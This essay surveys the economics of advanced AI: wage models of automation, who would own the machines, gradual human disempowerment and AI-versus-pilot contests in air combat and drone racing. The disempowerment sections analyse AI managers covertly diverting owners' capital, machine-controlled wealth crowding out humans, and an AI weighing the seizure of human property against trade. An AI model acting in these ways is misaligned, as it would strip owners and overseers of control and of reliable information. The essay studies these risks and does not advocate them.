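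### Korinek and Suh's race

Economists have built similar limits into models of the whole economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into tiny tasks ranked by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

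Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L the amount of labour. Spreading the capital over the automated tasks gives each one K/Φ, and spreading the labour over the rest gives each one L/(1 − Φ). Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ)

Korinek and Suh give an example of an economy with 10 units of capital and 1 of labour. If all tasks together count as 1 unit, then when machines can do half of them, there are 20 units of capital per unit of automated tasks and only 2 units of labour per unit of human tasks, so labour is scarce. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, the figures are 12.5 and 5. At 10/11, or about 91 percent, both are 11, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. Wages in the example rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop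 by about 85 percent before the share reaches 91 percent.

This example holds capital fixed. In reality, people save and invest, and more capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
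| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With their parameters, the wage collapses by 64 percent in the two AGI scenarios, from about 1.40 to 0.5. It then stays at 0.5 while output grows by 18 percent a year.

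*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the four scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them. If the hard tasks run out, wages collapse however much people save. If some always remain, the effect on wages depends on how fast machines take them over. With the same parameters, wages can keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, but above that rate investment cannot keep up.

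Some of Korinek and Suh's extensions to the model worsen the outlook for wages, and others improve it. If land or minerals, which are in fixed supply, earn 10 percent of output, then even in the business-as-usual scenario wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. But automating research speeds up technical progress, which raises wages along with the returns to capital. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people, and enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce.

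The model treats the whole population as one household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. A wage collapse therefore makes nobody in the model poor, because the household gains more from its capital than it loses in wages. A real household with no capital would lose wages without that gain.

### Restrepo's economy without us

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks at where such an economy ends up. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that enough computing power, or compute, can replicate any kind of human work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He accounts for the human touch by assuming that a machine therapist, for example, may need a lot of extra compute to match or outdo a human one.

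He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, does not. Machines eventually do at least part of every type of bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Restrepo explains why machines would end up doing some of the same work as people, even though comparative advantage implies that each should specialise. Suppose an economy needs two things, A and B, and machines make only A while people make only B. The supply of A would grow with the number of machines, but the supply of B would stay fixed, so the economy could not keep growing unless machines made B as well.

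In the long run, someone who does the same work as the machines earns

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the person's work

This is the ceiling from the trading example, with compute in place of machine time. People earn less than the ceiling for supplementary work that only they do, because if they cost more, automating the work would be cheaper.

Wages therefore stop growing while the economy expands, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might one day exist. Ten billion brains would manage 10²⁸, so the computers could do 10²⁶ times as much. His title comes from the idea that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy hardly anyone would notice.

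Yet he also proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result because the two papers use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which labour is the only input. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already have plenty of machines to work with, which is why their wage begins at 1.40. In their model, a worker with no capital would earn 0.5, exactly the wage after the collapse, so full automation takes away everything that capital had added to wages.

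Restrepo acknowledges that his proof that wages would not fall fails if production also needs land or other scarce resources, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He can still show that the total income from wages and land would not fall. This helps farmers who own their land, but tenants could still end up worse off.

### Barnett against Smith

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on those scarce resources. He writes output as

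Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI that can do any job), K is capital, and W is land or anything else in fixed supply. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If labour and capital both grow n times while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage.

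This decline is slow, and better technology could easily offset it for a long time. Barnett agrees that wages might well keep rising for years after AGI arrives, but he doubts that technology can improve forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, each new machine will push wages down.

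Among humans, starvation sets a lower limit on wages by reducing the number of workers until pay recovers. AI workers do not eat, so wages can fall to the cost of running them, as Hanson predicts for ems. That may be well below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He makes clear that these are guesses, not outputs of his formula.

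Smith replies by pointing to a different kind of scarcity, that of compute. Suppose some compute could provide a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of engineering, using it for medicine would forgo $1,000. So the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much. However much compute there is, it is still limited, so someone has to choose how to use it, and Smith argues that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it.

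His example depends on the $2,000 that the compute would earn elsewhere. Since the doctor does a fifth of what the AI does, her wage can be at most a fifth of that amount. If engineers run out of such valuable projects and the best alternative use is worth $100, she can charge at most $20. Comparative advantage guarantees only that compute will always have some price, which could be low. Restrepo's model gives reason to worry about this, because in it the price settles at a fixed level no matter how rich society becomes.

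Smith is closer to Barnett than his title suggests. In the version he republished in 2026, he stresses that he had only called well-paid jobs possible, and only if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips might do that, because people don't need chips to live, but a shortage of energy would limit people too. Smith explains the fate of horses in the same way. Their feed was getting cheaper, but they also needed stables on expensive city land and people's time to look after them, and people found better uses for both the land and the time. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from using up the land and energy that people need.

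So the dispute is largely about which shortage comes first. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that chips will stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* supports him for the next few years, estimating that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once if they use the most advanced models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, against a world workforce of more than three billion. But with efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents.

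Barnett is looking much further ahead. Companies can end a shortage of chips by building more factories, but they can't make more land. His argument looks stronger over a century than over a decade, and his own probabilities reflect that. If he is correct, Smith's remedy of limiting the land and energy that machines may use is also the right one, because it would keep them from crowding people out.

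### Jobs before the last step

Much of the worry about jobs today concerns people starting their careers. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* Shortly before, a LinkedIn executive had reported that AI was already starting to take jobs from new graduates. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so employment figures from 2026 could not confirm or refute it.

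Epoch AI found in 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. If replicating an hour of somebody's work costs $1,000 in compute today, at that rate it would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two, and the ceiling on their wage would fall with it. Most jobs are harder to define than a mathematics problem, so the cost of replicating real work may fall much more slowly.

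Even if employment in 2026 were perfectly healthy, we could infer little from it about a later stage when machines can do everything. The number of horses on American farms was still growing more than a century after the invention of the steam engine, because steam engines could pull trains but could not plough most fields. In Korinek and Suh's fixed-capital example, wages do very well until machines can do 83 percent of tasks. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation, but throughout that time people had other tasks to move to.

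Rising output per worker is not reassuring either. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) divided a constant harvest by the falling number of horses on farms. By this measure, horses became more productive every year, and the last one in the country would have been the most productive of all.

Large job losses among beginners in law or programming would be just as hard to interpret. They could be the start of a permanent collapse in wages or the first years of the bout of automation Korinek and Suh describe, in which wages later recover. The two scenarios look much alike until it becomes clear whether any tasks are left that only people can do.

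### What a horse could not do

Leontief took the comparison with horses seriously, but he also wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote.

Unlike horses, people can also own things. When a tractor saved a farm money, the farmer kept all of it and the horse got nothing. A person can lose her job to a machine while her pension fund profits from it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also have income from investments. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but it does not conflict with Korinek and Suh's model or with Restrepo's.

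Unlike horses, people can also vote to change the outcome, for example by supporting a tax on machines or a law that reserves some jobs for humans. Leontief wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up workers' incomes, so that people would share the remaining work and still have enough to live on. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could greatly benefit workers in an AGI scenario, though society would give up a growing share of its possible output.

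Not everyone has these protections. A person who owns nothing and cannot vote out their government has to rely on wages or the goodwill of others, much as horses did.

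## Owners who no longer work: whether property keeps people relevant

If people own the machines that replace them, perhaps they could stop working and live on the profits, as heirs and landlords already do. They would still decide what the economy produces, because they would hold the shares and spend the dividends.

An heiress who has never had a job remains relevant today, but like pensioners and children, she relies on other people. They run her companies, guard her house and judge her lawsuits. In an economy run by superintelligent machines, she would depend on the machines for all of this.

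### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, argue that full automation would make ownership the source of nearly all income. Capital has historically earned 20 to 40 percent of income in developed countries. The economist Thomas Piketty thought that fortunes grow more unequal over the generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts them. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Robots that can do the worker's job would end this correction, because extra capital would stay useful without extra workers.

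Krugman (2026) cites evidence in *The New Inequality* that wages are already a declining share of American national income, though that is far from a world in which nobody earns a wage.

Most people own very little of what would gain in value. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42 percent hold no shares. The richest 1 percent hold 54 percent of the shares that American households own in public companies, while the poorer half hold 1 percent. Poorer families keep much of their wealth in their homes, which robot factories would have no use for.

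Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to about 0.95, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. In practice the rich save more and get better returns, so the gap would keep widening. Christiano doubts that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had much predictable effect on today's world, but thinks the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives could last a very long time.

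L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, also expects money to become more powerful. Drago and Laine (2025) explain why in *The Intelligence Curse*, which includes a later version of his essay. Rich people today cannot easily hire great scientists, who are rare, hard for outsiders to judge and often committed to their own ideas. With AGI, anyone who can pay for the chips could have a copy of a great AI scientist. But L Rudolf L meant the essay as a warning rather than as reassurance for savers. In a note he added later, he said his main concern was that society would have less reason to care about humans at all, and complained that many readers had taken the essay to be about money or inequality between people.

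### Aristocrats and mill owners

Even the rich might lose their position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and lost its power to entrepreneurs.

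In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of the paper's authors gives three reasons to expect humanity's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. New technology creates new forms of capital, investors can't easily buy a slice of all of them, and AI systems will know more than the people whose money they handle. A landowner in 1780 held the most valuable kind of property in the country, but many of the great fortunes of the next century came from mills and railways. The founder of a mill could pay for the next one out of his profits, without selling the landowner a share.

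An index fund, which buys a little of every large public company, may not solve this problem for today's savers because it leaves out private companies. Private companies held 19 percent of American corporate capital by the time Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8 percent in 2000. Trammell and Patel use this trend to argue that rich people will get further ahead of poor people, and Millidge's supporters can use it to argue that machines will get further ahead of both groups.

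The comparison with the aristocracy has a weakness, though, because the mill owners were people and the law let them keep what they earned. If an AI system founds a profitable company today, the profit goes to whoever owns the system. Trammell and Patel assume that this will continue, and that future entrepreneurs will be property that parents leave to their children. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. This could happen without a change in the law, because a machine that manages a fortune no human understands could control that fortune while a human remains its legal owner.

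### How fast a share can shrink

Suppose that people control capital H, and machines control capital M and use it for their own purposes. If human-controlled capital grows g points a year more slowly than the rest, the ratio between them after t years is

H/M = (H₀/M₀) × e^(−gt)

where H₀ and M₀ are the starting amounts. If people start with 99 percent, the first ratio is 99 to 1. Their share reaches half when the ratio falls to 1, which takes ln(99)/g ≈ 4.6/g years.

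| Gap in growth, g | Human share falls to 50 percent | To 10 percent | To 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |
| 0.01 (1 point a year) | After 460 years | After 679 years | After 919 years |
| 0.05 (5 points a year) | After 92 years | After 136 years | After 184 years |
| 0.30 (30 points a year) | After 15 years | After 23 years | After 31 years |

The decline is slow at first. With a gap of 5 points, people would still hold 91 percent after 46 years, half the time it would take them to lose their majority, and few governments would treat that as an emergency.

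A falling share also does not have to make anyone poorer. If machine-controlled capital grew 30 percent a year and human-controlled capital 25 percent, compounded continuously, people would have nearly 150 times as much capital after 20 years, while their share fell from 99 to 97 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy does.

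Competition for land shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. If people and machines each spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, people can afford a share of the land equal to their share of the wealth. With 50 percent of the wealth, they would live very comfortably. With 1 percent, they would get about 1 percent of the land, which could not feed eight billion people by present farming methods, even if they could afford plenty of virtual goods.

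### What opens the gap and what closes it

The formula does not explain why people's capital would grow more slowly, but one reason is that people spend money on themselves. The law requires American foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, though Trammell and Patel note that foundations can largely avoid this requirement. If an owner spent 5 percent of her wealth each year, and a machine earned the same return but reinvested everything, she would fall behind at about g = 0.05.

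But her spending does not have to rise with her wealth. Suppose she starts with $1 million, earns 30 percent a year and always spends $50,000. To pay for that forever, she needs to set aside only

$50,000 / 0.30 ≈ $167,000.

The other $833,000 can grow untouched, so she ends up about 17 percent behind the machine and stays there. If she earned 5 percent, the same spending would use up the whole return on her million, and her fortune would never grow. In a fast-growing economy, people could eat well and still keep most of their share, as long as they didn't buy more as they got richer.

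Managers are harder to deal with. Shareholders already worry that a chief executive will expand the company for personal gain at their expense, and an AI manager would understand the business far better than they do. If AI managers divert a fraction λ of each year's growth into assets they control, and both sides reinvest everything, the human share is multiplied by 2^(−λ) each time the economy doubles, so it halves after 1/λ doublings. If the managers divert 10 percent, halving takes ten doublings. That would be about 140 years in an economy that grows 5 percent a year, but less than a year in Hanson's economy of emulated minds, which might double every month or so.

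The managers in this example need no capital of their own at the start, and nothing they do has to look like theft. They might overpay another machine for advice, or keep profits in the company for projects the owners cannot evaluate. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that capital will hold its value only while reliable information remains available. An owner who has one AI system write the accounts and another audit them has to trust both.

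Taxes could widen the gap or close it. If governments taxed human owners but could not reach machine-controlled assets, people would fall behind faster. A yearly tax of 5 percent on machine-controlled capital would cancel a gap of 5 points, as long as the capital stayed where the government could tax it. Trammell and Patel explain why it may not. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she might put all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the second country would have twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need strong international coordination, and that full automation would make such coordination harder.

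Another way to close the gap is to forbid machines from owning anything. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership among their remedies but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that doesn't. AI managers that reliably worked for their owners would help more, because no country would lose money by using them.

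Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated or even unnoticed assumptions. One such assumption is that owners will still be able to enforce their claims. A share certificate does not stop anyone from taking over a factory, so the owner needs a court to rule in her favour, someone to carry out the ruling, and a state willing to provide both.

### Why states look after people

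Kulveit and colleagues think that states have served their people partly because they needed them. People influence a state openly when they vote or protest. They also influence it by being useful, which is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without its people. The paper describes three ways in which AI could change this:

- States need taxes, and most of them tax people's work. To collect more, a government has to keep people healthy and productive, and so it builds schools and roads. If the revenue comes from AI companies, it has less to gain from this.
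- Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and they have families among the people they are told to control. Machines would remove this restraint, as would armies that need no people.
- Human officials and judges interpret the law and sometimes soften it. If machines draft the law and apply it, people may find it hard even to understand what rights they have.

This theory explains some historical cases. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues say this helped both countries become democracies within two generations.

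A government funded by taxes depends on its citizens, but if it paid them a basic income from the profits of AI instead, they would depend on the government, and any official who could stop the payments would have power over everyone who receives them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would solve their economic problem by relying more on a state that has less reason to listen to them. Giving everyone shares that the state can't easily take back would reduce this danger, though courts would still have to protect the shares.

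In Drago and Laine's blunter version of the theory, powerful organisations care about ordinary people only because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Drago and Laine call the loss of the first reason the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse. According to Krugman, Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the controversial claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run than others.

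### Two kinds of oil state

Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test. Drago and Laine name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman. Their main example of neglect is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, and where an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

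Congo is a poor test of the resource curse because decades of war could have kept the country poor without it. Unmined minerals do not pay for a government, and the World Bank, in the passage that Drago and Laine quote, blames conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

Equatorial Guinea is a better comparison with Norway because it also has a small population and a lot of offshore oil. Teodoro Obiang had already ruled it for more than a decade when the oil money arrived in the 1990s. His family became very rich, while much of the population stayed poor. Norway was an established democracy with independent courts before it found oil, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. The blog post *The Resource Curse* also credits Norway's success to institutions that were strong before the oil came.

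Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern makes sense. Oil money strengthens whoever controls the state when the money arrives, and in Norway that was the voters. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a government neglects people as soon as it can. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) also finds that the experience of Norway, Australia and Chile does not support the idea that resource wealth must crowd out manufacturing, though this concerns a country's industry more than how its government treats people.

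However, Norway's government still depends on its people, who work, pay high taxes and serve in the army. If it ignored them, it would face strikes as well as lost elections. Norway therefore shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while they still have other kinds of power. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang has oil but still has to keep his soldiers and officials loyal. A government that used machines as soldiers and officials would be freer than he is to neglect everyone, so the outcome could be worse than Equatorial Guinea's.

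The comparison suggests that timing matters. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislatures should tax AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A later government could repeal the tax, but repeal would probably be harder if millions of voters already received the money and expected it to continue.

### How likely is a gradual loss of power?

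Estimates of the risk of gradual disempowerment vary widely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the guess that it is ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts a 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and the record of rentier states provides no basis for calculating such figures.

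*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI might not be bad, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could govern better and give people more effective control over their lives. This is a fair point if the AI works for people in general. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is not enough for each system to do what its designers intend. An AI could faithfully serve a company or ministry that no longer has any reason to serve people, and the better it did its job, the less that company or ministry would need people.

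In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that speed up the loss of human influence but leave out those that would slow it down, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people who expect AI to make them powerless might organise long before it does, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He also thinks the history of weapons shows that inventing a technology does not settle how people will use it.

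Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. The two sides may be describing different periods. A strike by lorry drivers can stop a country today but would achieve nothing once lorries drive themselves, so Jedlička's objection is strong while people still have work to withhold and weaker afterwards. He also does not promise that the resistance would end well, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

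Even if people lost their influence, they might regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues make a better case for the loss than for its permanence. Many peoples have recovered power that seemed permanently lost, but from rulers who needed their labour or obedience, so past recoveries are weak evidence about rulers who need neither.

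Barnett raises a different objection in reply to Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* post (2025). The aristocracy lost power peacefully during the Industrial Revolution, and hardly anyone now regrets it, so he asks whether a peaceful decline of humanity could also be good. But the aristocrats' great-grandchildren could become doctors or stand for parliament, and the people who gained power were other humans whose lives improved. The descendants of human owners could not take up the new trades, because machines would do them better. And if the machines feel nothing, nobody would enjoy what people had lost. If the machines have lives worth living, as a contented em might, Barnett's comparison is much harder to dismiss.

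### Who would enforce a human claim?

Trammell and Patel believe people could keep political power without work. They argue that power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy, and that the ability to destroy may remain widespread even when people are no longer needed for production. They give the example of a worker who could blackmail the rich with an engineered virus, though they hope for something much less dangerous. They compare the problem to exercise, since people once got fit by working and had to start going to the gym when work became less physical. They hope society can find a similar substitute for the power that used to come with work.

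The *Gradual Disempowerment* author's comment on Trammell and Patel's essay convincingly answers the virus example. A virus kills people but does not harm a state that runs on machines. If the virus did give people power over the state, the state would have a reason to keep fewer people and to hold them somewhere safe, under guard.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein suggest giving machines a reason to respect human claims. They argue that if AI systems had limited legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, they would benefit from a legal order that also protects people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system could gain 20 units by seizing human property, after allowing for the risk of failure, and that this would end all trade with people. If people can confiscate whatever it earns, it has nothing to gain from trade and may as well seize what it can. If the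 law lets it keep 3 units a year from trade, and trade continues from one year to the next with probability q, it can expect to earn

3 + 3q + 3q² + … = 3 / (1 − q)

This is more than 20 if q is above 0.85, so the system does better by keeping the peace if it expects trade to last more than about seven years on average.

The argument is strongest while people have something to offer. As machines improve, an hour of human work saves them less and less, as in the trading example with goods A and B. If trade with people were worth only 0.1 units a year to a machine, q would have to be above 0.995, which means trade would have to last more than 200 years on average.

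Salib and Goldstein could answer that machines would still need property law to deal with each other. If one machine robbed human owners, the others might reasonably fear being robbed next. That fear would give people some protection even if they had nothing to trade. But laws have often protected one group's property while denying another group the same protection, and machines could easily agree on a rule that covers only machines.

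Giving AI systems rights would also create the rival owners in the shrinking-share formula. As long as only people and their companies can legally own things, M stays at zero, at least on paper. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AI systems, called A-corps, and considers the objection that they would accumulate resources and speed up humanity's loss of power. It replies that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, that governments could redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

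One clear advantage of A-corps is that someone harmed by an AI system could sue a company with assets, even if nobody admits to owning the system. Lawmakers could allow this and still limit how much A-corps may own, or tax their capital enough to keep g near zero. But if an A-corp refuses to pay and the bailiffs are also machines, the person who won the lawsuit will get the money only if the bailiffs obey the court.

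## Air combat and drones: what happens to the human in the loop

So far, people have supplied the force that courts and states rely on. If machines fight better, competition between states might push people out of war as tractors pushed horses off farms. Air combat offers some of the clearest evidence, because engineers have staged contests between human pilots and AI, several with published scores.

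### Five dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year teaching AI programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range dogfights. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven teams and then a human pilot, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently completed the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

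Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the human pilot, Banger, fought the program five times, each in a different scenario, using only guns. The program won all five rounds. Banger lasted longer each round but never hit it. If the two had been equally good, the program would have had about a 3 percent chance (1 in 32) of winning all five.

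So the program was almost certainly better at this game, but the simulation gave it advantages. It had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, and Banger had formed his habits under such rules, which did not apply to the program. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the trials, thought the program might also have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

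Machines may have another advantage in the air, because a pilot can black out in a turn that the aircraft would survive. It made no difference here, because the program stayed within the F-16's limits and Banger felt no acceleration in his simulator, which if anything helped him.

### From the simulator to the sky

In 2023 AI programs flew a real jet, the X-62A, against F-16s with human pilots over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified for experiments. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A started some of the fights at a disadvantage, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights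 with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Kohler's account, which the Air Force published, gives no score.

The closest thing to a score comes from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024. Three versions of the AI flew in 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. Kendall called it "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. This is one official's impression, and none of the three versions was the program that beat Banger. Still, the AI's lead over human pilots seems to be considerably smaller outside the simulator.

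### Racing with and without perfect information

Drone racing better shows how much perfect information helps, because three human champions raced against AI systems with and without it. Human pilots fly small drones from the ground, wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera. In the races that *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes, a motion-capture system around the track gave the AI its drone's almost exact position, and the AI was faster than all three champions.

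Another system, Swift, used only the sensors on its own drone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced it against the same champions in three-lap races on a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races, including 5 of 9 against one champion, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower.

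Swift still had some advantages. It responded to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras took four times as many pictures a second as Swift's. Swift also did not account for its opponent, so it took risks even when it was well ahead. The humans could slow down to protect a lead, cope with a change in the lighting, and carry on after a crash if the drone still flew.

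In April 2025 independent organisers held a race in Abu Dhabi that limited AI drones to one camera and onboard motion sensors. A team from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026). Their drone finished two of its heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14. None of its three opponents recorded a time against it, but the drone recorded no time in the final either, so apparently neither side completed the course. Two other AI teams lost to humans in the quarter-finals.

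By 2025, AI could beat champions without perfect information, but it was still fragile. The version that won the Delft team's time trial completed only five of its seven flights, while a slower version completed 88 percent of its 43 flights. In a separate race between four AI drones, the Delft drone flew into a slower one because nobody had trained it to notice other drones. Its vision also depended on the rectangular shape of the gates. A human pilot can adapt to a new shape without training, and air combat is very unlikely to involve gates at all.

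### The flights of 2026

In military tests, AI has also begun to use real sensors. In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. An infrared sensor tracked the T-38, and the AI used the readings to steer into position. Earlier tests had used simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, gives no count of failed attempts and no comparison with a human pilot.

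In July DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. A pilot on board can take over by flipping a switch. The programme's manager said "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust such AI in the confusion of combat. The same month a US Air Force combat drone fired a real air-to-air missile, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*. In 2024 the Air Force was already planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times article *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader* (2024).

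These drones could make use of the machine's tolerance for acceleration. None of the earlier contests tested it. The racing pilots sat on the ground, and the X-62A always carried people, so the AI had to avoid acceleration that would make them black out.

### What a quarter of a second costs

Suppose that two aircraft fly towards each other and the distance between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. A human pilot takes about a quarter of a second to react. In that time the gap closes by

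600 m/s × 0.25 s = 150 m.

The next table repeats the calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Example | Distance at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 s | Swift's response time | 24 m |
| 0.22 s | An expert drone pilot's response time | 132 m |
| 5 s | A person checks what is on a screen (invented figure) | 3 km |
| 100 s | A person asks a superior for permission (invented figure) | 60 km |

At gun range, a hundred metres can decide who gets the first shot, so an air force has a strong reason to let the machine fly the last few seconds. But someone also has to decide whether the other aircraft is an enemy, and that takes longer than a quarter of a second. At 60 kilometres, a person may have time to make that decision and even to consult someone else. Speed is therefore a stronger reason to replace the human pilot than to replace the human who decides whether to attack.

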